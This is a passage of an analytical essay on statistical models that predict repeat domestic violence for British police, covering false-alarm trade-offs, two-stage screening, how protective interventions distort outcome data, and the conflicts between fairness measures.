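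The forest achieved this by flagging 8,166 calls, or 50.4% of the total. Violence followed 1,283 of them, so 15.7% of its flags were correct, almost the same as the officers' 15.6%. The other 6,883 were false alarms, or 10.86 for each case of violence it missed, which matches the ratio the researchers report. If scaled up in the same way as their estimate, these figures would mean about 13,200 more false alarms a year from the forest than from the officers.

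Most of the improvement came from flagging more calls. If police had flagged 8,166 calls at random, they would have missed about 951 violent cases. That would have achieved about 70% of the drop in missed cases from 1,702 to 634. The rest came from the forest's ability to distinguish higher-risk calls from lower-risk ones.

The extra flags may still be justified. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the totals can be compared by counting each miss as 10 and each false alarm as 1.

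| Rule | Calls flagged | Violent cases missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 1,917 | 0 | 19,170 |
| Officers' high grades | 1,380 | 1,702 | 1,165 | 18,185 |
| Flag every call | 16,203 | 0 | 14,286 | 14,286 |
| Forest using DASH | 8,166 | 634 | 6,883 | 13,223 |
| Forest using police records | 7,314 | 587 | 5,984 | 11,854 |
| Forest using both | 7,076 | 561 | 5,720 | 11,330 |

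At this ratio, treating every call as high risk would be better than relying on the officers' grades, and the forest using DASH has a weighted error total only 7% lower than flagging everyone. This is because the average call has a risk of 11.8%, already above the 9.1% cut-off. A model can improve on flagging everyone only by finding calls that are safe enough to leave out. Grogger and colleagues describe their model as most useful for predicting who is unlikely to be violent again.

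Their figures on repeat calls show how much depends on the ratio. The rate of recorded violence rises from 6.7% for first calls to 28.8% for the eighth and later calls. Suppose police knew only how many times a couple had called, and applied the threshold rule to that number.

| Cost ratio | Cut-off | Calls to flag | Share of all calls | Share of violent cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None | 0% | 0% |
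| 2.5 | 28.6% | Eighth and later | 9% | 21% |
| 5 | 16.7% | Sixth and later | 15% | 30% |
| 10 | 9.1% | Second and later | 56% | 75% |
| 15 | 6.3% | All | 100% | 100% |

Raising the weight of a missed violent case from 5 to 10 times that of a false alarm almost quadruples the share of calls graded high, from one in seven to more than half. A police force therefore cannot treat this weighting as a technical setting.

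Simply flagging every repeat call also compares well with the forests. At a ratio of 10, its weighted errors would total about 12,400 units on the scale used above, less than for the forest using DASH and only about 4% more than for the forest using police records. The comparison is approximate because the rates come from all 165,064 calls, not only the test calls, but it suggests that most of the forests' predictive power comes from whether the couple has called before.

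### The same number of flags

Grogger and colleagues also compared the models with the officers more fairly, by training the models to flag about as many calls as the officers had graded high risk (8.5%).

| | Calls flagged | Violent cases found | Violent cases missed | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' high grades | 1,380 | 215 | 1,702 | 15.6% |
| Forest using DASH | 1,040 | 243 | 1,674 | 23.4% |
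| Forest using police records | 1,388 | 456 | 1,461 | 32.9% |
| Regression using both | 1,339 | 483 | 1,434 | 36.1% |

With almost the same number of flags, the random forest using police records found more than twice as many violent cases as officers and raised 233 fewer false alarms. This is better evidence of skill than the drop to 634 misses, because it would require no extra police work. The forest using DASH fell short of its target and flagged only 6.4% of calls, so its count of violent cases found is a little low. Flagging the eighth and later calls would again come close to the forest using police records, with 28.8% of flags correct.

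Still, the forest using police records missed 76% of the violent cases. Even a perfect model would have missed at least 28%, because 1,380 flags cannot cover 1,917 cases. A police force that can protect only one caller in twelve will leave many victims without help, however good its model is.

### Screening in two stages

To deal with the false alarms, Grogger and colleagues propose screening calls twice, as doctors do for breast cancer. A physical examination picks out women who may have the disease, and a more expensive and precise test, the mammogram, then clears many of them. For domestic abuse calls, the model would do the first screening from police records:

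1. The call handler asks for enough details to identify the victim and the suspect.
2. Software retrieves both people's records and passes them to the model.
3. If the model predicts no violence, the call gets low priority.
4. If it predicts violence, the handler asks further questions and chooses between high and intermediate priority.

Handlers would spend less time on calls the model rates as low risk and have more time for the others. The researchers add a rule from Berk's earlier work, that handlers should overrule the model only when they have information it lacks, such as a credible threat. That exception is important at the call stage because the model predicts violence over the next year, while the handler also has to judge what is happening during the call. A woman whose partner is attacking her for the first time may have no police record, and the model would tend to give her a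 low score.

The second screening sorts only the calls that the first one flagged, so it cannot recover violent cases that the first one missed. With the forest using police records at 10:1, the first screening flagged 7,314 calls, 18.2% of which were followed by violence. It missed 587 of the 1,917 violent cases (31%), all of which would get low priority unless the handler stepped in.

The questionnaire is worthwhile only if it separates dangerous calls from false alarms well. Suppose it keeps 60% of the flagged calls that are followed by violence and 40% of the false alarms, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.64 would allow. False alarms would fall from 5,984 to about 2,400, and a quarter of the remaining flags would be right. But the questionnaire would also clear 532 calls that were followed by violence. The cleared calls would have an average risk of 12.9%, above the 9.1% cut-off, so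 the police should not clear them if one missed case counts as much as ten false alarms. With that weighting, the total of errors would rise from 11,854 to about 13,600. A questionnaire that kept 80% of the dangerous calls and only 20% of the false alarms would lower the total to about 9,700, but no questionnaire discussed so far comes near that accuracy in ordinary police use.

Grogger and colleagues report in a footnote that they tried a second stage. They took the calls flagged by the model based on police records and trained another model on the DASH answers to separate the true alarms from the false ones. This second model flagged very few calls, whatever the cost ratio. That fits their finding that adding DASH to the police records lowered the misses only from 587 to 561. They hope that another questionnaire, perhaps an existing tool such as ODARA, would do better, but they did not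 test one.

CEP recommended the two-stage approach again in its 2025 policy brief, without mentioning the failed trial. According to the brief, machine learning can cut the "error rate" to 6.1%. That figure is the share of "safe" predictions that were wrong for the forest using both police records and DASH, at 10:1. Predicting "safe" for every caller would be wrong 12% of the time. The same forest was wrong about 38.8% of all calls, because it flagged 43.7% of them and most of those flags were false alarms. A minister could easily misread the brief as saying that the model is right about 94% of all calls. The brief also states that machine learning found up to 1,234 repeat attacks that DASH missed, whereas the researchers' 2020 tables give a net gain of 1,141 for this forest.

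## When protection changes the outcome being predicted

A woman tells an officer that her partner has threatened to kill her. The officer grades the case as high risk, and local services find her a safe place to live where her partner cannot reach her. A year later the police file shows no further violence, so a researcher testing the officer's grades counts the case as a false positive. But the officer may have been right, and the protection may have worked. The researcher cannot tell from the file, because it would look the same if the partner had never meant to come back.

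This problem is called censoring because the protection hides the outcome that the officer predicted. Similar problems arise wherever people act on a forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes US school districts that give extra help to pupils they predict are unlikely to graduate. The help is meant to prevent the predicted outcome, which makes the forecast's accuracy hard to judge.

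### How a good predictor comes to look useless

Suppose police attend 1,000 cases and grade 100 as high risk. Without protection, violence would follow in 40 of those 100 and in 80 of the other 900. Police then protect the victims in the 100 high-risk cases.

| | No protection | Protection stops half of attacks | Protection stops 80% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence after a high grade | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
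| Violence after a lower grade | 80 of 900 | 80 of 900 | 80 of 900 |
| Share of violent cases graded high | 33% | 20% | 9% |
| AUC of the grades | 0.633 | 0.556 | 0.495 |

The officers' judgement is the same in every column, but it looks worse as protection becomes more effective. In the last column, violence is slightly less common after a high grade (8%) than after a lower one (8.9%). Officers who graded at random and offered useless protection would leave almost the same record, so nobody could tell from the file alone which had happened.

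Suppose officers gave a high grade to every case with a death threat and to no others. A model trained on these records would wrongly learn from the last column that a death threat makes a case slightly safer. If the police then used the model to decide whom to protect, the threatened women would lose their protection and 40 of them would be attacked instead of eight.

The same problem can arise with QRISK3, a score that predicts the risk of heart disease over ten years. Doctors may prescribe statins to patients with high scores. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model* (2024) explains that a model retrained on those patients' later records would underestimate the risk of similar people. Replacing the old score with a new one does not solve this. According to *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), the new model also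 learns the effects of the old score, so its predictions become biased once the old score is no longer used.

The British partner model predicts a lower risk for couples in conflict over contact with children, which may be another example of protection changing the outcome. If other people's protection explains this, the risk will stay lower only while those people are involved.

### Three questions that need different evidence

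Police could ask what will happen under present practice, what would happen without protection, or how much protection would help. In an invented example, the partners of 100 women in group A mostly ignore court orders, while the partners of 100 women in group B mostly obey them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked without protection | 40 | 20 |
| Attacked with protection | 36 | 8 |
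| Attacks that protection prevents | 4 | 12 |

If a police force now protects only group A, a model trained on its records will predict a risk of 36% for A and 20% for B. Those figures are right for planning next year's workload, provided that the force keeps protecting the same women. An officer grading a case needs the risk without protection, which is 40% for A and 20% for B. If the force can protect only 100 women, it prevents three times as many attacks by protecting group B, although group A's risk without protection is twice as high. Group A needs a different kind of protection, since the present kind lowers its risk only from 40% to 36%.

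Even a very accurate prediction of violence does not show how many attacks protection would prevent. To estimate that, researchers have to compare protected people with similar unprotected people. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, studied this problem for medical warning systems. They concluded that tests without data on the intervention need strong assumptions, give only a best case, or measure nothing useful. The British partner model found 69 harmed victims in 10,000 cases. That number is a best case of this kind, because extra protection could spare all 69 only if it never failed.

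### What protection achieved in Manchester

*Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023) estimated the effects of two police responses in about 154,000 incidents between male and female partners. The responses were pressing charges and assigning a high-risk grade, which brings services such as safety planning, housing and help with restraining orders. The researchers used the couple's history, the DASH answers and other details to estimate each incident's chance of getting each response. They then compared the treated and untreated incidents, giving more weight to untreated ones that resembled the treated ones.

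Charges cut recorded violence over the following year by about 5 percentage points, or almost 40% of the average rate. The high-risk grade had an estimated effect of less than one point, and the true effect could easily be zero. Before adjustment for danger, charges appeared to cut violence by only about 2 points, and violence was about 4 points more common after a high grade.

Charges reduced violence most in the cases that looked most dangerous. Black and colleagues used 80% of the data to find groups in which charges had different effects, then checked those groups on the other 20%. Charges cut violence by 13 points, and by 18.5 points in the check, when the victim had answered "yes" to at least seven DASH questions and the abuser had been accused of more than one domestic abuse crime in two years. In the least serious group, the reduction was between 1 and 2 points.

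The researchers found no group that reliably benefited from a high-risk grade. If the services offered after a high-risk grade do not prevent violence, a more accurate model will not prevent it by referring more high-risk victims to them. The services may still help victims in ways that police files do not show, such as with housing or money.

These estimates assume that the data contain everything that influenced both the police response and the later violence. If officers give some cases a high grade because of danger they never record, the grade will look less beneficial than it is. Victims whose abusers were punished might also stop calling the police, which would make charges look more effective than they are. To check this, the researchers separated incidents by who had called. The effect of charges was at least as large when someone other than the victim had reported the incident,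 which suggests that a drop in victims' calls does not explain it.

### Simple checks in the earlier British studies

To test whether protection had distorted their Manchester models, Grogger and colleagues (2020) dropped every case graded high risk and retrained the models. Most of the regression weights kept their sign and size, and the models made similar errors. The researchers concluded that services for high-risk victims had not unduly influenced the predictions.

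This is reassuring about those services, but the later study suggests that charges are the response that matters, and the check left most incidents that led to charges in the data. Black and colleagues' sample sizes imply that about two-thirds of these incidents did not have a high grade. Dropping the high-risk cases also cannot be used to judge the officers' predictions, because it removes the ones that protection may have made look wrong.

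Turner and colleagues (2019) instead added charges and disposals (the ways police close a case) to a regression based on the officer's grade. The AUC rose only from 0.544 to 0.545 for partners and from 0.543 to 0.549 for relatives. Turner and colleagues (2022) repeated the check on their newer data and found no improvement. They also cite an earlier analysis of a smaller dataset from another force, where adding referrals to multi-agency conferences did not help. They infer that intervention probably had little effect on the outcome.

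That inference is weak. Police tend to charge the more dangerous abusers, so the extra danger and the benefit of the charge partly cancel out. A charge can therefore prevent a good deal of violence and still be almost useless for prediction. Similarly, the Manchester effect of 5 points looked like 2 in the raw data.

Turner and colleagues' other argument is much stronger, because it relies on the victims whom officers missed. In 10,000 of the 2019 partner cases, 528 of the 560 victims who suffered serious harm had a lower grade, and protection after a high grade cannot explain these cases. If protection had prevented half of the serious harm to victims with a high grade, the officers' true positive rate would have been 11% without it, instead of 5.7%. Even if all 362 victims with a high grade would have suffered serious harm without protection, the rate would have been only 41%.

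### Correcting the officers' record

Grogger and colleagues (2026) tried to undo the censoring. Existing corrections compare strict and lenient officers, which works only if cases are assigned to officers by chance. Assignment was largely random in the West Midlands study of arrests, but Manchester police do not assign officers randomly. *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024), an earlier talk on the same project, describes an alternative that uses causal forests. These resemble random forests, but they search for types of case in which treated and untreated people had different outcomes. They then estimate how much the intervention changed the risk in each case.

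The researchers then use the recorded outcome to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose that violence followed in 15 of 100 protected cases, and that the forest estimates that protection lowered the risk by 5 percentage points. Without protection, violence would have followed in about 20 cases, so about five of the 85 apparent false alarms were correct warnings.

As expected, the corrected data showed more true positives and fewer false positives than the police records, but the officers' predictions were still poor, and in some cases worse than chance. A rough calculation from the earlier Manchester figures also suggests that the correction is small. About 41% of high-risk cases led to charges, compared with about 9% of the others. If charges had the average effects that Black and colleagues estimated, correcting for them would raise the share of high grades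 that were right from 15.6% to about 18%, and the share of violent cases that officers flagged from 11% to about 12%.

The correction depends on the estimated effects of protection. If officers protect women because of dangers not recorded in the data, the forest will underestimate those effects, and the corrected figures will still understate how well the officers did.

Figures for individual officers are also noisy. Grogger's talk covers officers with at least 100 cases. At Manchester's average rates, about 12 of those 100 cases would involve later violence and about nine would receive a high grade. An officer who gave those grades at random would miss all 12 violent cases about a third of the time. One officer's poor result is therefore weak evidence, and the pattern across many officers is better evidence.

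### What officers overweight and overlook

To find out why the predictions are poor, Grogger and his co-authors ran two regressions on the same facts from DASH and police records. One estimated how each fact changes the chance of a high grade, and the other how it changes the chance of later violence, corrected for censoring. A reported threat to kill the victim raised the chance of a high grade by 11.5 percentage points more than it raised the chance of violence. The gap was 9.2 points for threats to children and 8.4 points for an injury in the current incident. Grogger calls this overreaction and suggests that such facts come to mind most easily.

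These gaps are not conclusive, because a grade is a yes-or-no decision while risk changes gradually. An officer with perfect judgement who gave a high grade only above a 12% risk would change the grade to high if a threat raised the risk from 11% to 13%. Other results are harder to explain this way. Almost all the "yes" answers on DASH made a high grade more likely, but 13 of them were associated with less violence after adjusting for the other facts.

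The researchers also found signs of representativeness bias, the tendency to give too much weight to features that seem typical of an outcome. A feature is representative if it is more common in cases with later violence than in other cases. Psychological theory predicts that the bias will be strongest for rare features. Nine representative features, including strangulation, the use of weapons and the victim's isolation, were rare, each present in fewer than 17% of cases. All nine made a high grade significantly more likely.

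The abuser's problems with alcohol or drugs and previous trouble with the police were two common representative features, but neither affected the grades. Yet alcohol and drug problems do predict further violence and are present in nearly 40% of incidents, so officers overlook many victims who are at risk. CEP reports that an abuser's use of alcohol makes a charge more likely but a high grade less likely.

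The 2026 abstract also reports evidence of categorisation (judging a case by the type it seems to belong to) and of selective attention to some facts. Officers have little chance to correct these habits. Grogger cites research in three forces, where few officers could remember any training in risk assessment and supervisors rarely gave feedback. Censoring also makes learning harder, because an officer who protects a victim and hears of no further attack cannot tell whether the warning was right.

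Officers also know things that DASH does not ask about, such as what they saw in the home. Higher-skill officers used this information to improve their predictions, while lower-skill officers used it in ways that made theirs less accurate. Training that encourages officers to trust their own judgement could therefore improve some officers' predictions and worsen others'. The finding also complicates the rule that staff should overrule a model when they have information it lacks, because the benefit depends on who overrules it.

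### Predicting risk under a stated response

A model can avoid part of the problem by predicting what would happen under a particular response. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) defines such a prediction as a person's risk if they followed a given treatment strategy. For a victim of partner violence, a model might give one risk if police take no further action and another if they charge the abuser. Ordinary accuracy tests do not work for these predictions because many people in the test data received a different response from the one specified. Keogh and van Geloven adapt the usual measures, including calibration and AUC, to estimate how accurate the predictions would be if everyone had followed the stated strategy.

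Predictions of the risk without a protection order should also last longer, since they would not become outdated merely because courts issued more orders. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that a model's error rates can change when people intervene more or less often, even if the model stays the same. The stronger protection orders available throughout England and Wales since November 2026 could have this effect on any model trained on older police records.

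Repeated calls also make prediction harder because a couple's record at the third call already reflects what police did after the first two. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) addresses this problem for patients who see a doctor repeatedly and may receive several preventive treatments. The risks predicted by its final model differed from the estimated true risks by about 0.1 percentage points on average. But the method requires researchers to know which factors cause which, which is much harder to establish for a violent relationship than for a well-tested drug.

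Police forces would also need better evidence on whom protection helps. One option from medicine is a hold-out set, a group of people whose care the score does not influence, so that their outcomes reflect the risk without the score's effect. For partner violence, this could mean leaving some women without protection they would have received because of the score, which would be hard to justify if the protection works.

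Researchers could also compare people just above and just below the score at which protection begins. Their risks are almost equal, so a difference in later violence would probably come from the protection. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk* (2025) extends this design to models and cut-offs that change over time. The police would have to apply the cut-off consistently, which British officers do not do with DASH. The comparison would also measure the effect only near the cut-off, so it could not show how well protection works for the women in the greatest danger.

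## What it would mean for a prediction to be fair

Wherever police set the cut-off for protecting victims, they will make mistakes, and the mistakes may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Researchers have proposed several tests of whether a tool treats groups fairly, each comparing a different rate between groups. When recorded violence is more common in one group, a tool that passes one test usually has to fail another.

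### Comparing groups

Turner and colleagues found that serious harm followed within a year in 4.3% of partner cases in the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, and in 2.6% of cases in the four least deprived tenths. Suppose that their model's overall true positive rate (19.1%) and positive predictive value (16.5%) applied in both kinds of area, and that police attended 10,000 couples in each.

| | Most deprived areas | Least deprived areas |
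|---|---|---|
| Victims seriously harmed | 430 | 260 |
| Harmed victims flagged | 82 | 50 |
| Harmed victims missed | 348 | 210 |
| False alarms | 416 | 251 |
| Harmless cases not flagged | 9,154 | 9,489 |

If false positive rates were equal, people who do no further serious harm would be equally likely to be wrongly flagged in every group. This tool does not meet that standard. Among cases with no further serious harm, it flags 416 of 9,570 (4.3%) in the most deprived areas and 251 of 9,740 (2.6%) in the least deprived, so the false positive rate is 1.7 times as high in the most deprived areas.

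The false negative rate is the share of cases with later violence that the tool misses, or 1 minus the true positive rate. If it is equal across groups, a woman who is about to be seriously harmed is equally likely to be missed wherever she lives. The tool meets this standard, because it misses about 81% of harmed victims in both areas.

Equal positive predictive value, or predictive parity, means that a flag is equally reliable in every group. The tool passes this test too. In each area 16.5% of its flags are correct, so an officer has no reason to take a flag from one area more seriously than one from the other.

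Calibration within groups requires the predicted probabilities to be accurate in each group separately. The table cannot test this because it shows flags, not probabilities. If a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual re-offending rate of 14% in the deprived areas and 6% elsewhere, an officer who knew this would have good reason to treat two women with the same score differently. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) make this argument for calibration in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

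A calibrated tool can still differ in predictive value between groups. If most flagged couples have a risk of 9% in one area and 20% in another, every score may be accurate, yet flags in the second area are right about twice as often. Chouldechova (2017) points out this difference in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. She also considers a simpler test, that a tool should flag the same share of every group, but finds it hard to justify for predictions of re-offending. The invented tool fails this test because it flags 5% of couples in the deprived areas and 3% in the others. In a protection scheme, equal shares would mean ignoring that more women are harmed in the deprived areas.

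### Fairness to one person

Turner and colleagues note that comparing groups protects only their average members. One alternative they describe is individual fairness, which requires a tool to treat similar people similarly. Two women whose partners have identical police records can get different scores from the British model, because it also counts the domestic abuse incidents that police recorded in each woman's neighbourhood over the previous two years. The woman whose neighbourhood had more incidents gets a higher score. To judge whether that is unfair, someone has to decide whether neighbourhood should count when comparing the two women. Turner and colleagues say that measuring similarity is "fraught with difficulty".

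A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group and had everything that follows from membership changed too. Suppose a Black man has four past charges but would have had two if he were white, because police would have stopped him less often. A model that gives higher scores for more charges would score him higher than if he were white, so its prediction is not counterfactually fair, even if ethnicity is not among its predictors.

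The prediction also depends on whether the victim reported past violence. A woman from a community that distrusts the police may have suffered three earlier assaults and reported none. If she had grown up elsewhere, the file would show three calls and her predicted risk would be higher. So the same model could overstate the danger from one man and understate the danger to another man's partner.

This test comes closest to addressing the worry about biased policing, but it is the hardest to carry out. Researchers would need to know how group membership affects arrests, calls and charges, and nobody can observe what a man's record would have been if he had a different ethnicity. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, warn that the assumptions behind such causal methods often cannot be checked against data.

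### Why the group tests conflict

The conflict between the group tests is a matter of arithmetic. Take a group of *N* cases with base rate *p*. Violence follows in *pN* of them, and the tool correctly flags TPR × *pN*, where TPR is the true positive rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms on average. At a PPV of 16.5%, that is about 5.1 false alarms for each correct flag. The group's total number of false alarms is therefore

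TPR × pN × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* harmless cases gives the false positive rate, FPR:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova uses this identity to show that a tool with equal predictive values cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates when base rates differ. For the two kinds of area, with the same PPV and TPR in both, it gives:

- most deprived: (0.043 / 0.957) × (0.835 / 0.165) × 0.191 = 0.043, or 4.3%
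- least deprived: (0.026 / 0.974) × (0.835 / 0.165) × 0.191 = 0.026, or 2.6%

The false positive rates match the base rates only by coincidence, because the last two factors multiply to about 0.97. With PPV and TPR fixed, the false positive rates differ from each other only because the base rates differ. They would be equal if the base rates were equal, if every flag were correct, or if the tool found no violent cases.

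Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for probabilities. They ask for calibration within groups and for two further conditions, that violent cases should have the same average score in every group, and that harmless cases should too. Call these averages *x* and *y*. In a calibrated tool, a group's overall average score equals its base rate, so

p = px + (1 − p)y

For given values of *x* and *y*, only one base rate solves this equation, unless *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means the tool predicts perfectly. An imperfect tool therefore cannot meet all three conditions for two groups with different base rates. If the base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three by giving everyone the same score, but that score would not help anyone decide whom to protect.

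Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The theorem applies to scores from any source, so a police force would face the same limits if it returned to officers' judgement.

A police force can choose which rate to leave unequal. The table below uses the same base rates and gives the figure for the most deprived areas first in each cell.

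| What the force keeps equal | False positive rate | True positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value and true positive rate | 4.3% / 2.6% | 19.1% / 19.1% | 16.5% / 16.5% |
| Predictive value and false positive rate | 2.6% / 2.6% | 11.3% / 19.1% | 16.5% / 16.5% |
| False positive and true positive rates | 3.6% / 3.6% | 19.1% / 19.1% | 19.2% / 12.4% |

The second choice would miss more victims in deprived areas. In 10,000 cases there, the tool would raise about 169 fewer false alarms but identify 49 harmed women instead of 82. Chouldechova found the same problem with COMPAS, the risk score used in Florida. Matching the false positive rates of Black and white defendants at equal predictive value would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who re-offended.

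Chouldechova suggests that the third choice may be preferable in some settings, and that a court could achieve it by using a different cut-off for each group. If the risk factors separate dangerous from harmless cases equally well in the least and most deprived areas, a cut-off of 10% in the least deprived areas would require one of about 16% in the most deprived. A woman with a 13% risk would then qualify for protection in the least deprived areas but not in the most deprived, which is hard to defend in a scheme meant to protect women in danger.

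### When the recorded base rates are wrong

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any table of cases, even one built from bad records. But with bad records, *p*, the recorded rate of violence, is not the rate at which violence actually happens. PPV and TPR then also describe what was recorded, which may differ from what happened to the women.

Suppose that 430 in 10,000 women are harmed in both the least and the most deprived areas, and that police records are complete in the most deprived areas but miss 170 of the 430 in the least deprived. If the tool flagged none of the 170, its real true positive rate in the least deprived areas would be about 12%, not 19.1%. If it flagged them as often as the recorded victims, about 32 of its apparent false alarms there would have been correct. Its flags there would be right 27% of the time, compared with 16.5% in the most deprived areas, and its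 real false positive rate would be 2.3%, still well below the 4.3% in the most deprived areas. In both cases, the tool would perform unequally across the areas even though the real base rates are equal.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova found the same pattern in the COMPAS data, where police had re-arrested 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants. They supposed that the real re-offending rates were equal, with another 12% of white defendants having re-offended without being caught. Under most assumptions about the scores of those uncaught defendants, the gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants were larger than those calculated from the arrest records. No assumption made both error rates equal for the two groups at the chosen cut-off. For simplicity, they assumed that there were no false arrests and that the records of Black defendants were complete. They call these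 assumptions implausible but say that dropping the second would not change the character of the results.

Better records would therefore not guarantee a fairer tool, and equal error rates in the records are no proof of equal treatment.

### The accused and the victim

A false alarm brings the victim extra support in a protection scheme, but at a bail hearing it may send the accused to jail. Chouldechova shows that if a high score adds a fixed penalty, the average extra penalty for people who do not re-offend differs between groups by that penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If each flag added 60 days in custody, men who do not re-offend would serve about 2.6 extra days on average in the deprived areas above and about 1.5 in the least deprived areas. A few of these men would serve the whole 60 days and the rest none.

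When a flag brings help, the more important comparison between groups is of the people the tool misses. *Case Study* (2020) reaches this conclusion about a scheme offering social services to people at risk of committing further minor offences of any kind. It also explains that a scheme able to help only a few people should compare true positive rates rather than negative prediction errors, because the negative prediction error stays close to each group's base rate whomever the tool flags. In the invented areas it is 3.7% and 2.2%, against base rates of 4.3% and 2.6%.

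Partner violence is unusual because both people who could be harmed by a wrong prediction are known. When a tool fails to predict a burglary, the victim may be someone nobody could have identified in advance, but when it misses partner violence, the victim is usually a woman already named in the file. A tool can be fair among the accused but not among victims, or the reverse. Fairness among the accused means that harmless men from different groups face the same risk of a false alarm, while fairness among victims means that women in danger from different groups have the same chance of protection.

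Testing the two demands also requires different data. Turner and colleagues grouped their cases by the victim's ethnicity and neighbourhood, which suits a tool for protecting victims. Their comparison cannot show whether the model falsely flags Black men more often than white men, because it does not group cases by the ethnicity of the accused. A couple of mixed ethnicity would fall into different groups depending on whose ethnicity was used.

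When both partners belong to the same group, a change that helps one may harm the other. Equal false positive rates would spare 169 men in the deprived areas a false flag, but the tool would miss 33 more women in the same neighbourhoods. Sparing 169 harmless men is a strong argument for the change at a bail hearing, where a flag could mean jail, but a weak one if a flag brings only a visit from a support worker.

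In practice, a protection tool may come to harm the accused. If police also use its flags to decide whether to seek an order removing him from his home, a false alarm does him substantial harm, so the force also has to check false positive rates by the group the accused belongs to.

### Passing a test without being fair

A tool can pass a fairness test in ways that help nobody. The clearest example comes from a forecasting contest run in 2021 by the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. It concerned re-offending of all kinds by people on parole. Entrants predicted each person's probability of re-offending, and the organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0). For the fairness prize, they multiplied two terms:

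(1 − Brier score) × (1 − difference in false positive rates between Black and white parolees)

A prediction counted as a false positive only if it was above 50% and the person did not re-offend. *A note on the multiplicative fairness score* (Mohler and Porter, 2021) reports that only 29% of the parolees re-offended, so an entrant could easily keep every prediction below 50%. The two false positive rates would then be equal, at zero.

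Giving every parolee a 29% risk, for example, would produce a Brier score of 0.206 and a fairness score of 0.794. A more accurate forecast, with a Brier score of 0.19 but a three-percentage-point gap in false positive rates, would have a fairness score of only 0.786. Mohler and Porter conclude that the formula encouraged forecasts that nobody would re-offend.

One prize-winning team, Gio Circo and Andrew Wheeler, deliberately biased their predictions so that everyone was "low risk", a solution they call trivial in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model* (2022). Wheeler (2021), in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*, reports that the team also won the second round overall despite the bias. Predictions kept below 50% can still rank people by risk, which helps explain the win. But the yes-or-no forecast was the same for everyone, so no woman would get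 help from a protection scheme that relied on it.

Making predictions worse can also equalise error rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a simulation in which false positive rates became equal once the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random, with an AUC of 0.57. Using those scores to decide whom to jail would have selected Black defendants almost at random rather than identifying the most dangerous.

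A false positive rate can fall even when no prediction changes. If police in the most deprived areas began recording about 6,500 more trivial arguments, none of which led to a flag or to serious harm, the false positive rate there would fall from 4.3% to 2.6%, although the same 416 couples would still be wrongly flagged.

Anyone who checks a tool for equal error rates also needs to see how high those rates are, how many people the tool flags and what share of violent cases it finds. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) describes a range of trade-offs between overall error and the error rate in the worst-off group. On the COMPAS data, the model with the fewest errors overall had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst-off group. Reducing that rate to zero raised the overall error to 44%, but a court could choose a limit in between, such as a false positive rate of 5%.

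### Ways to reduce disparities

Developers can try to reduce disparities by changing the data, the training or the cut-offs. Two detailed attempts to do so by changing the data or the training concern re-offending in general, so neither shows what would happen with partner violence.

Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, used 300,000 arraignments in a large US city to forecast whether people would have no re-arrest, a non-violent re-arrest or a violent one. In the full data, 11% of Black people and 7% of white people had a violent re-arrest. The predictors left out race, gender, juvenile arrests and arrests for minor offences, over which police have the most discretion. Berk and Elzarka trained boosted trees on data from white people only and applied them to everyone, so that the algorithm would treat Black people as if they were white.

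This did not remove the disparity. The algorithm forecast a violent re-arrest for 16% of Black people and 9% of white people. Replacing Black people's counts of past arrests with their square roots raised the figure for Black people to 21%. Berk and Elzarka next gave violent re-arrests less weight in the white training data, which reduced the forecasts to 5% of Black people and 3% of white people.

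They regard the smaller gap in forecasts between Black and white people as politically more acceptable, but the gap shrank mainly because the algorithm now made so few forecasts of violence. According to their published counts, it missed 91% of the Black people and 92% of the white people who had a violent re-arrest, compared with 72% and 77% before the change. Black people were about 1.6 times as likely as white people to get a forecast of violence before the change and twice as likely afterwards.

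Berk and Elzarka also report that ordinary training on everyone's data had already produced nearly equal results, with violent re-arrest forecast for 12% of each group. In that test, however, 10.1% of the people listed as white and 10.4% of those listed as Black had a violent re-arrest, although the rates in the full data were 7% and 11%. Berk and Elzarka do not explain the difference, and a mistake in dividing the test data by race would produce it. Nearly equal error rates are easy to achieve when base rates are nearly equal, so this test is weak evidence that ordinary training is fair. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether training on white people made the disparity larger.

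Berk and Elzarka admit that giving less weight to past or future violence also discounts the harm to its victims, who often come from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The same objection would apply to partner violence, where giving less weight to new assaults would remove warnings of danger to identifiable women.

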